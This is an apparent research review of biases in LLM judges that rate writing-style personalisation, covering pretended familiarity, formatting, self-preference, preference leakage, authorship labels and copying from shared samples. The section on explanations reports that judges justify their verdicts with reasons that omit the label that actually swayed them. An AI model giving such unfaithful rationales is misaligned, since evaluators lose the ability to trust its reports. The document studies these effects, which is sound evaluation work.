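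An author's texts on different topics may also differ in style, because people change how they write. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, built a German benchmark from a fan fiction site, taking same-author pairs from different stories or discussion threads. The F1 scores of the systems they tested fell by up to 0.21 as the gap between two texts grew towards ten years. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), an analysis of 40,000 authors, likewise found that their style varied with conversation, genre and time. A researcher who pairs Dan's budget emails with his old holiday blog may therefore be testing whether the judge can recognise his style despite a change of genre. A better test would vary the topic and keep the genre and period the same.

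Another option is to hide the content words. POSNoise, described in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their grammatical class and keeps function words and punctuation. Dan's "will bring the new numbers" would become something like "will VERB the ADJECTIVE NOUN". This removes the topic, but it also removes his favourite words. The paper applies POSNoise only to its non-neural methods, because neural models depend on the meanings of words. An LLM judge would probably struggle with masked text for the same reason.

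No known method removes topic completely. *Consistent yet Contextual* drew on StyleDistance but acknowledges that its model may still use topic as a shortcut. Miralles-González and colleagues cite earlier work in which supposedly topic-neutral features correlated with topic, and they doubt that style and content can be fully separated. Part of the overlap is real, because people write more formally about some subjects than others.

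### Apparent familiarity and polish

A text can also seem personal because it addresses the reader like an old friend. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether this alone would raise a judge's score. They studied the style of reply a user likes to receive, not imitation of the user's own writing, but their judge rates how well a text suits a person in similarly broad terms.

Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts three times, once without special instructions, once told to write as if it knew the user well, and once told to be warm. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B answered them once, without special instructions. Neither model had any information about a user. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each answer's overall quality and then its personalisation. It rated personalisation under three conditions: with no description of the user, with a randomly chosen list of user attributes, and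 with a persona.

| Answers | Quality | Personalisation, no description | Personalisation, attributes | Personalisation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, no instructions | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| 27B, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| 27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| 0.8B, no instructions | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The paper's introduction gives only the persona result, a rise from 0.81 to 1.78, while the discussion in its appendix highlights the 369% rise from 1.90 to 8.89 in the same experiment. The stated scale of 1 to 10 can't apply to the persona ratings, because two of the averages are below 1. The paper doesn't explain this, so the persona figures are safer to use for comparing answers than as scores on a known scale.

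The jump to 8.89 is the most dramatic result, but that judge had no description of the user and could only assess whether an answer looked written for somebody in particular, which these answers did. The results in the other two columns are more worrying because the judge had a description to check against, which is closer to what a style judge does. Pretending to know the user still raised the score by 12.5% with the attribute list and more than doubled it with the persona. With the attribute list, warmth scored slightly higher than pretence (5.56 against 5.48).

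Polish can also raise personalisation scores. Going by the paper's table, the large model scored about 19% to 43% higher than the small one, although neither knew anything about the user. (The paper's text gives this as 16% to 30% higher, but that is how far the small model's scores were below the large one's.) With the attribute list, the gap between the models was 1.46 points, more than twice the 0.61 that answers gained by pretending to know the user. Those answers got lower marks for quality than the plain ones, so in their case the judge was not just rewarding good writing. If one laboratory tests its personalisation method on a large model and another uses a small one, the first may get the better score even if its method does nothing.

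Spohn and colleagues reduce both effects by asking the judge about one trait at a time, such as how casual or how elaborate a reply is. They chose traits where neither end of the range is better than the other, so a well-written reply has no automatic advantage. They also checked candidate judges by having them score replies both for following a trait and for avoiding it. On a 1-to-10 scale, the two scores should add up to about 11, but a judge that simply rewards good replies will give high scores for both. The benchmark then assigns users' preferences at random, which cancels the remaining bias on average.

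They chose gpt-oss-120b partly because it did well on this check, yet the same model gave a score of 8.89 to answers that only pretended to know the user. A judge that answers narrow questions consistently may therefore still handle a broad one badly. Charm is less likely to sway the judge on a narrow question like "Does the draft avoid capital letters?" than on a broad one like "Does this sound like Dan?", but narrow questions miss any trait of Dan's writing that nobody thought to ask about.

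### Length and formatting

Judges may also favour a text because it is long or neatly laid out. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured these preferences in five models and tested ways to reduce them. The paper's main finding is that "style bias" is the largest bias, but it uses the term for a preference about formatting rather than writing style. Judges with this bias prefer text with headings, bullet points and bold type (markdown formatting) to plain prose with the same content.

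The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the formatted text minus the share in which it picks the plain one. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the formatted text scores +1. The length score is calculated the same way, using 50 pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other. In the table, "reasoning" means the judge compares the texts step by step before deciding. "Combined" adds a scoring rubric and runs each comparison in both orders, counting it as a tie if the verdicts differ.

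| Judge | Formatting, all subjects | Formatting, creative writing | Length, basic prompt | Length, reasoning | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.40 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 0.00 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

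Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, whereas four of the five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. However, the human result comes from only two people, who agreed on just 53% of the pairs. The preference was also much weaker for creative writing, which is closer to personal writing than the mathematics and coding questions are, though there were only 20 judgments in each category.

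No method corrected every bias. Reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but it moved the length scores of the four judges other than Gemini 2.5 Pro, including Claude, towards longer answers. On 400 comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the combined method raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But Claude's formatting score with that method was 0.73, slightly worse than with the basic prompt, so a judge can agree with people more often and still keep the bias that matters for a particular comparison.

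Judging each pair in both orders can lower accuracy. All five judges had almost no preference for the first or second position (0.04 at most), so there was little bias to correct. On a separate benchmark where one answer is clearly better, treating conflicting verdicts from the two orders as ties lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.734 to 0.623, because it discarded correct verdicts. The same could happen in any style test with one right answer, such as deciding which of two emails Dan wrote.

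Soumik recommends giving all texts the same formatting before a judge compares them. That makes sense for factual answers, but layout and length are part of a person's writing style. If a user never writes more than two lines, a judge should mark down a draft with five bullet points, and removing the bullets would hide that mismatch. The judge is biased if it prefers the bulleted draft despite the user's habits. A researcher could test for this by padding one of the user's real emails, or adding bullets to it, and checking whether the judge still picks the original.

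### Self-preference

In the impersonation tests described earlier, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* found that each model had a characteristic style, different from those of the human authors and the other models. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text in its own style or that of a related model. This is a particular problem in style personalisation, because a draft that succeeds in sounding like Dan has lost much of the phrasing the judge would favour.

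There are two common explanations for why LLM judges prefer their own text. One is that they recognise it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which LLM judges could recognise their own text and preferred it. The other is familiarity, meaning that a judge favours wording to which it assigns a high probability, whether or not it could identify its source. *UDA* (2025) mentions this possibility. It also reports that when several models judged the same answers, some rated their own answers higher than the other judges did and some rated them lower, with a range from −38% to +90%.

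A model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones, so recent work tries to separate bias from deserved preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their true quality. If the judge's scores average 8 and the gold scores average 7, the difference of 1 counts as bias, regardless of how the answers compare with a rival's. The method depends on accurate gold judgments, which are hard to get for style, since the people who annotated Jangra and colleagues' drafts often could not choose between them.

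*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that judges also make ordinary mistakes, especially on hard questions. It compares how often a judge wrongly picks its own inferior answer with how often it wrongly picks a similarly inferior answer by another model of about the same ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. If a judge wrongly picks its own answer in 30% of cases and the other model's in 28%, only two percentage points count as self-preference.

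Style researchers can apply this test more easily than most, because they know that the right answer is Dan's real email. The judge would compare that email with a draft it wrote itself, and with an equally unconvincing draft by another model. Its self-preference would be the difference in how often it wrongly picks each draft.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, so that generated prose could not affect the scores. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they showed no self-preference. They even scored their own selections slightly lower after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. Labeling a selection as the judge's own did change the scores. If the blind result holds more widely, self-preference in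 blind tests comes from the text itself, through its phrasing or its quality. Hiding the name of the model that wrote a draft would then not be enough to prevent self-preference in a style judge, because the judge still has to read the phrasing.

It is also unclear whether stronger models are more biased. *UDA* states that larger and more capable models often show stronger self-preference, but Soumik cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that found no strong correlation between self-preference and a judge's ability.

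### Preference leakage

A judge can be biased towards text that another model wrote. Developers often train a small "student" model on text generated by a larger one, and the student picks up some of the larger model's patterns. If the larger model or a related one then acts as the judge, it may favour those patterns. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. It could easily happen in style personalisation, for instance if a developer trains a small model on thousands of imitations written by a GPT model, then asks another GPT model whether the small model's text sounds like the user.

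In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models in pairs on two benchmarks of general questions.

The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives the same student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini favours its own student to the same degree, the score for the pair is 20%. Because both judges are given the same answers, a student doesn't raise the score just by being better.

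With Mistral students, the average leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage affects most pairs, but every large score involves Gemini, so the results support a narrower conclusion.

Leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, the leakage score dropped from 23.6% to 8.9% when close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were the judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When the student was given four of the teacher's answers in its prompt instead of being trained on them, the score was −2.7%. A system that puts Dan's emails in a prompt is therefore less exposed to leakage than one trained on machine-written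 imitations of him.

Recognition does not seem to be the cause, since the judges identified their own students' answers with only 30% to 53% accuracy, depending on the judge and the format. The answers did contain detectable habits, because a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove, one at a time, three kinds of habit that a style judge is supposed to examine. With Gemini 2.0 replacing the earlier Gemini as a judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without features of style such as sentence rhythm and punctuation, to 9.8% without formatting, and to 11.2% without characteristic wording.

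The researchers tested whether the preference was deserved by having GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already compared, where one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4. They measured error bias, which is how often the judge picked the student's answer when people preferred the other answer, minus how often it picked the other answer when people preferred the student's. A judge that made both errors equally often would score 0, and GPT-4 scored 17.8.

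Most of the remedies did little. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 15.6, while a changed prompt (18.3) and paraphrasing the answers (18.7) made it slightly worse. Paraphrasing would also be a poor choice for a style judge because it would remove Dan's habits along with the machine's. The best result, 7.3, came from contextual calibration, which uses a separate set of examples to estimate the judge's bias and then adjusts its scores. Another option is to use a judge unrelated to the generator, but a researcher may not know which models are related because most developers don't disclose what their models were trained on.

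## How labels change verdicts on the same text

A label saying who wrote a text, or when, can sway an LLM judge. To measure this, researchers keep the text the same, change only the label, and count how many verdicts change. Suppose a judge compares two replies, one labelled "written by a person" and the other "written by AI", and picks the first. If it picks the other reply after the researcher swaps the labels, the labels probably decided the verdict. Judges sometimes answer an identical prompt differently, so researchers repeat each comparison or turn off random sampling. This method doesn't require knowing which reply is better, which makes it useful for style, where people often disagree.

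### Thirty versions of a bus story

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 of these retellings in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a competing version by rewriting Queneau's plainest retelling to follow a short instruction, such as to use a Cockney dialect. 556 people and 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, chose the version that better matched the named style.

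Each person judged under only one condition (blind, correct labels or swapped labels), while each model judged under all three. The models saw the labels "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The table shows how often the judges chose the machine-written version. The gap is the figure for swapped labels minus the figure for correct labels, in percentage points.

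| Judges and labels | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Models, "award-winning AI" against "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
| Models, "AI-authored" against "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| The same neutral labels, no random sampling | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 |

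The models had no preference between Queneau's text and GPT-4's when neither was labelled, but with labels they strongly preferred whichever text was presented as human. Both labels changed at once, so the design can't show whether the models penalized the "AI" label or favored the "human" one.

Haverals and Martin express the gaps as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions as h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. It gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, so going from 50% to 60% gives 0.20 and going from 85% to 95% gives 0.34. For the models, p₁ is 0.641 and p₂ is 0.298, so h is 0.70. For people, h is 0.28. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap was in the same direction for all 13 models, with h ranging from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

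The original labels were not a clean test of bias because they named Queneau. He invented these exercises, so a judge could reasonably treat his version as the standard and prefer it. Haverals and Martin describe the gaps with the other labels as comparable, but the neutral wording cut the gap by a third, to about h = 0.47, which is still a substantial bias. People never saw the neutral labels, so the finding that models are 2.5 times as biased as people applies only to labels that name Queneau.

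On the Cockney exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped ones. Written Cockney has no fixed standard, so some inconsistency is understandable. The lipogram must avoid the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4 broke it nine times and Wright never did. Even so, the models chose GPT-4's lipogram in 23 of 36 runs when it carried Queneau's name, up from 11 of 38 with the correct label. Among people, the number choosing it fell from 12 of 31 with the correct label to 6 of 33 with Queneau's name. Language models are bad at spotting individual letters, which may have made them rely more on the label.

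In a second experiment, 14 models each judged Queneau's texts against versions by all 14. The gap was 25.8 points, but 32.5% of the 5,846 verdicts changed when the labels did. The gap is smaller than the share of changed verdicts because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The two figures imply that about 29% of verdicts moved towards the text labelled human and about 3% away from it.

### Source and date labels on answers and stories

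*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on choosing the better of two texts, using 100 pairs of explanatory answers from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, the prompt gave each text a made-up source (human, expert, LLM or unknown) or date (1950 or 2025). GPT-4o chose the first story in 78% of pairs when it was labelled human and the second was labelled LLM, and in 62% when the labels were swapped, a shift of 16 points. Gemini's shift was 22 points.

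In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the test on six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for stories. Each figure is the shift, in percentage points, towards the text with the label named first. The figure in brackets is the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | Human or LLM | 2025 or 1950 | Educated or uneducated |
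|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 (0%) | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 (1.5%) | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 (0%) | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 (0%) | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 (0%) | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Both papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables report the difference between two selection rates. Opposite changes cancel out in that difference too, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than the tables show.

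The smallest shifts deserve some suspicion. On the Reddit answers, the human label added only 6 or 7 points with GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. Gender labels shifted verdicts by up to 6 points in no consistent direction, and the researchers treat that as no effect. But the human label shifted all four judges' verdicts in the same direction.

Some LLM judges resist source labels on some tasks. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. People gave comments with faulty logic an average of 3.35 when the label named a human author and 2.53 when it named AI, while the models' ratings barely changed. This may be because a logical fallacy is a definite error, whereas a good story is a matter of taste, or because the models rated comments one at a time instead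 of seeing a "human" text next to an "AI" one. But *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that labels biased both people and LLM judges when they rated how far to trust a text.

### Newer judges and filenames

Most of the judges with large shifts are old or small, but Chae and colleagues found the label effect described in the previous section in all ten of their judges. All of these except the older Llama 4 Maverick date from late 2025 or 2026. The judges scored sets of story elements from 1 to 7, with each set labelled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They scored sets 0.43 points higher on average under the "own" label than under the "other" label, and whether the label was true made no difference. Compared with no label, Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets higher under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 scored them lower under the "other" label.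 Gemini 3.1 Pro did both.

When the same judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested whether a filename alone can change a judge's score. He gave four of his own documents, including an exam answer and part of a book, six filenames each, such as Document.md, Document_from_Sergey.md and Document_from_ChatGPT.md. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing from 0 to 10. Each judge rated every combination of document and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

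The average effects were small. Compared with the neutral and "Sergey" filenames, filenames containing a model's name lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. Effects on single documents were much larger. Claude's scores for the book excerpt differed by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename, which is 44% of the gap between its average scores for the best and worst documents. When the filename named Claude instead of a rival model, Claude's score for the excerpt was 0.56 points lower, but its score for the exam answer was 0.75 points higher.

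Four documents are too few to establish a general pattern, so Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by LLMs. This time all three judges scored files with a model's name 0.11 to 0.13 points below files with a person's name. A consistent preference accounted for about 18% of the variation due to labels with Claude and about 63% with the other two judges, and the rest depended on the document. An average over many texts can therefore show almost no bias even when labels substantially change the scores of individual texts.

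The effect of a filename may also depend on how the judge receives the file. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed it from uploaded files. In a small side test with Claude and the exam answer, the Claude filename raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25 when it was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the file was properly uploaded in a different setup.

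### Labels in a style prompt

A style evaluation can accidentally include such a label. The prompt might introduce one text as "Dan's real reply" and the other as "the assistant's draft", name the system that wrote each draft, or include a file called gpt_draft.txt. Based on these experiments, the judge would probably favour the text marked as Dan's, and a draft's score could depend on which system is named as its author.

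This is an inference, because none of these studies gave a judge samples of one person's writing and asked whether a draft sounded like that person. The Queneau experiment comes closest, since its judges had to match texts to a style, but they worked from the style's name and a short description. Ten of Dan's emails would give the judge more evidence of the style, which might weaken the effect of a label.

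How much harm a label does depends on the comparison. If Dan's real emails carry his name and the drafts carry a system's name, the labels widen the gap between them and make the system look worse at imitating him than it is. If every draft carries the same label, the ranking of systems is safer, but the label can still affect it, because in Popov's test the same filename helped some documents and hurt others. The prompt has to identify the samples of Dan's writing, but a researcher can leave out where the candidates came from.

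The effect of dates is harder to assess. Old emails are usually dated, and a judge that prefers text labelled 2025 to the same text labelled 1950 might also prefer a fresh draft to an older email. But a 75-year gap is a much stronger cue than the few years that most people's inboxes cover.

### Whether explanations reveal the bias

Many judge prompts ask for a reason along with the verdict, but the reasons may not reveal the bias. In the 2025 test by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges never mentioned a label in their explanations and instead justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and fluency. In the later test, Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points with the date, but it never mentioned the date in its explanations.

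Researchers also can't tell from an explanation that mentions a label whether the label changed the verdict. On the Reddit answers, 46% of Qwen3's explanations and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity, but the ethnicity labels shifted the models' verdicts by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. About half of each model's explanations mentioned the date, and the date labels shifted the verdicts by 32 and 37 points.

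Haverals and Martin compared the explanations that the same model gave for the same two texts under correct and swapped labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction version, such as "astrohelicoptering", when the text was labelled as human-written, but called them excessive when it was labelled as AI-written. Three other LLMs coded all 5,846 pairs of explanations. Where both explanations discussed vocabulary or spelling, the argument favoured a different text after the labels were swapped in 31% of pairs. For clarity, this happened in only 9% of pairs, so the labels had less influence on judgments of clarity. Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of the arguments that switched favoured the text labelled human.

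At least one argument switched sides in 96% of pairs where the verdict changed, compared with about 1% of pairs where it didn't. One would expect this from judges that choose first and justify the choice afterwards, as these did. Each explanation of "astrohelicoptering" sounds reasonable by itself, and the contradiction appears only when a researcher swaps the labels and reads both.

A judge asked for its reasons before its verdict could still leave the label out of them. Haverals and Martin cite earlier research in which misleading cues in a prompt changed a model's answer without appearing in its step-by-step reasoning. Neither they nor Marioriyad and colleagues tested this order, because both teams had the judge state its choice first.

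## How a user's history leaks into the verdict

A judge needs samples of Dan's writing to recognise his style, so his ten emails are legitimate evidence of habits such as avoiding capitals or signing off with "cheers d". But the emails can also contain leakage, which is information in the judge's input that lets it reach a verdict without assessing style.

A researcher can separate the two by asking whether a cue would still help with an email by Dan that neither the system nor the judge has seen. His lower case would help because he always writes that way, but the phrase "will bring the new numbers" belongs to one exchange with Priya and would not.

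Some cues are both a writing habit and a personal detail, such as "Cheers d", which contains Dan's initial. People also reuse whole sentences. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* compared three reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers with three the same customer wrote about other kinds of product, and found 58 sentences that matched exactly. A judge that gave no credit for repeated phrases would miss part of how people write.

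A user's history can leak into a verdict through samples that the system and the judge share, style profiles, the writing prompt, an earlier answer in the same call, and names or subjects that identify the user. Only the effect of the writing prompt has been measured directly with a style judge. The other routes are supported by indirect evidence, by evidence from other kinds of judging, or only by argument.

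### Phrases copied from shared samples

Suppose a system gets Dan's ten emails as examples, and the judge then compares the system's draft with the same ten emails. If the system copies "will bring the new numbers" from one of them, the judge may count the copied phrase as a match in style.

In a hypothetical example, a judge scores drafts from 0 to 1 on style match and on phrase overlap with the samples, then averages the two scores. System A copies a lot but imitates poorly, while system B imitates better and copies little. A can still rank above B because the average rewards copying.

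| Samples the judge compares with | System | Style match | Phrase overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the systems saw | A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Those the systems saw | B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Unseen samples by the same user | A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Unseen samples by the same user | B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

A wins by 0.45 to 0.30 on the shared samples, and B wins by 0.30 to 0.20 on the unseen ones, although the drafts are the same both times. A's overlap falls from 0.6 to 0.1 because the unseen samples exclude what it copied, leaving only the sort of overlap that comes from common or habitual wording. A modest change in the weights wouldn't fix this, because A stays ahead on the shared samples until style match counts for more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the score, and with a real LLM judge a researcher can't look up the weights.

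The Amazon study shows how much a model may copy. Six models each got three reviews by a customer and wrote a new one about a different category of product. The study then used LUAR to measure how close each new review was to the three the model had been given. An imitation passed if it was closer than the cutoff that best separated pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations passed 32.5% of the time, and no other model's passed more than 2.5%.

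However, Gemini had copied many sentences from the samples. The 200 reviews it wrote with a simple prompt contained 743 exact sentence matches, or nearly four per review. When a second prompt told the models not to copy any sentences or phrases, GPT-5.2 Pro's matches fell from 13 to 1, but Gemini still had 690. Gemini's pass rate was higher with this prompt (36%) than with the simple one (29%).

The researchers also measured partial copying. They divided the number of three-word runs that two sentences share by the number of distinct runs in the pair. One generated sentence read "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part", and the customer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". These share five of ten runs, so they score 0.5. The highest score for each customer averaged more than 0.9 with Gemini, compared with 0.33 between the customer's own reviews.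 The other models averaged less than 0.3, so they reused the customers' phrases less than the customers did themselves.

LUAR is not an LLM judge. The researchers also did not compare each imitation with the customer's other three reviews, which the imitating model had not seen, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's 32.5% would remain if its imitations were compared with unseen reviews. Copying may have helped Gemini. Across the 100 customers, the more words its imitations shared with the samples, the closer LUAR tended to place them (a rank correlation of −0.41 between overlap and distance), and no other model showed this pattern. An LLM judge would probably reward copied sentences too, since both texts are in its prompt, but this is an inference.

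Some studies of style avoid the problem by using different texts for imitation and comparison. Jangra and colleagues did this in their draft test. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang and colleagues divided each author's texts into two sets, one for each purpose.

### The same profile for writing and judging

A developer can give a system a description of Dan's style instead of his emails, so that it has less text to copy. But the judge may also work from a description of his style. If similar prompts produced both descriptions, the system has the judge's criteria in advance.

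PersonalBench, Sawant's benchmark introduced earlier, uses 50 bloggers, each with at least 200 posts to draw examples from and 50 more for testing. Qwen 3 32B wrote five posts per blogger with each of four methods, 1,000 in total. The unpersonalised method gave the model only a neutral summary of what to write about. The second method added five of the blogger's posts. The profile method replaced those five with a style description that a model had written after reading up to ten of the blogger's posts. The contrast method combined some of the blogger's posts with posts by three other people, as examples of what not to imitate, and measurements such as average sentence length.

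Sawant chose the judge, GLM-4 32B, from a different model family to limit self-preference. The judge answered five yes/no questions it had written about each blogger's style. It made the same-author decision in a separate call, where it compared the generated post with one real post by the blogger, called the reference post, and was instructed to ignore topic.

Sawant also had the judge assess real posts. Posts by the same author give the ceiling and posts by different authors give the floor.

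| Text | Trait match rate | Same-author rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, unpersonalised | 0.384 | 22% |
| Generated from five posts | 0.433 | 31% |
| Generated from a profile | 0.542 | 29% |
| Generated with contrasting authors | 0.447 | 36% |
| Real, same author (ceiling) | 0.427 | 30% |
| Real, different author (floor) | 0.390 | 7% |

The posts generated from a profile matched more of the listed traits than the bloggers' own posts did (0.542 against 0.427). A measure of how much a text resembles a person's writing should not rank an imitation above that person's own work. Sawant attributes this to circularity, because the profile and the judge's questions both come from asking a language model to pick out the main stylistic features of the blogger's posts.

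The prompts printed in the paper support this explanation. Both give the model the role of a forensic linguist and cover openings and closings, the use of questions, lists and asides, how the author addresses readers, and how the author handles vulnerability and humour. Using a different model family for the judge doesn't remove this overlap, because it is in the instructions.

Exaggeration may also have raised the profile method's trait score. The method required the generator to follow every detail of the profile, but real people don't show all their habits in every text. Dan might ask a rhetorical question in one email out of five. A draft that packs all his habits into three paragraphs could score higher than his real emails on a checklist, even one written by somebody who had never seen the profile. Sawant's results can't separate the effect of exaggeration from that of circularity.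 Either way, the higher trait score is poor evidence of a closer imitation, and the profile method had no matching advantage on LUAR.

A more basic weakness of the checklist was that it barely distinguished a blogger's own posts from other people's. Posts by other people, which set the floor, matched 0.390 of a blogger's traits. The blogger's own posts scored only 0.037 higher, less than a fifth of one trait out of five. The profile method beat the unpersonalised one by 0.158, about four times as much, so most of the difference in scores had little to do with telling one blogger from another.

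The questions also changed from run to run. When Sawant had the judge list traits three times for each of ten bloggers, the average overlap between two lists was 0.22 (shared traits divided by all distinct traits in the two lists). Two lists of five with two traits in common would score 2/8, or 0.25, so a typical pair shared slightly fewer than two. The paper doesn't explain how traits were matched. If matching required similar wording, the real overlap was higher. In the main experiment, all four methods were tested on the same questions for a given blogger, so a strange list would not automatically favour one of them. But a blogger's scores could look quite different if the judge wrote the list again.

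One of Sawant's examples shows what a checklist can miss. A blogger looked back at posts from a year earlier by inviting readers on a "Journey" and listing links to them. The version generated from a profile opened with "Cheers!!!" and continued with general thoughts about growth and change. Sawant considers the list of links distinctive of this author, but the prompt for writing the checklist questions excluded link patterns, so the judge could not mark the imitation down for omitting them. The profile prompt also asked for quotations of specific phrases, so some of the blogger's own words could reach the generator through the profile. Replacing the posts with a style description therefore does not fully prevent copying.

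### The author's words in the writing prompt

Many tests of style personalisation start from a text the user really wrote. A researcher turns it into a writing task, has the system carry it out, and compares the result with the original. If the task quotes the original, the system already has a sample of the user's style, whatever method the researcher is testing. For example, "Reply that friday's fine, will bring the new numbers" contains the user's lower case and phrasing, while "Accept the Friday meeting and promise updated figures" contains only the content.

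Sawant measured the effect by building the prompts in two ways. One used the first sentence of the real post, which in these blogs could be hundreds of characters long. The other used a neutral summary by a language model told to describe the topic without copying the blogger's words. The last column shows how much the trait match rate changed when the generator also got five of the blogger's posts.

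| Writing prompt | Trait match, unpersonalised | Same-author rate, unpersonalised | Change in trait match from adding five posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the real post | 0.587 | 50% | −0.080 |
| Neutral summary | 0.384 | 22% | +0.049 |

With first sentences instead of neutral summaries, the judge accepted half of the texts from a method that was supposed to know nothing about the author, compared with 30% of pairs of real posts by the same person. The method's trait match rate of 0.587 was also higher than any method's with neutral summaries.

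The last column suggests that a contaminated prompt can distort a comparison even when every system gets the same one. Adding five real posts appeared to make the imitation worse when the prompt used first sentences and better when it used summaries. The first sentence may have given the unpersonalised system most of what a few samples could offer, and samples from other posts may have pulled the text away from the tone of the post being imitated. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the individual averages (about 0.06 either way), so the reversal is less certain than the jump from 22% to 50%.

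This matters for other benchmarks that derive the task from the real text. In the draft test by Jangra and colleagues, for example, the requests came from the same texts that the judge used for comparison. The researchers modelled them on real chatbot requests, but any wording kept from the original texts could still have narrowed the gap between the two drafts.

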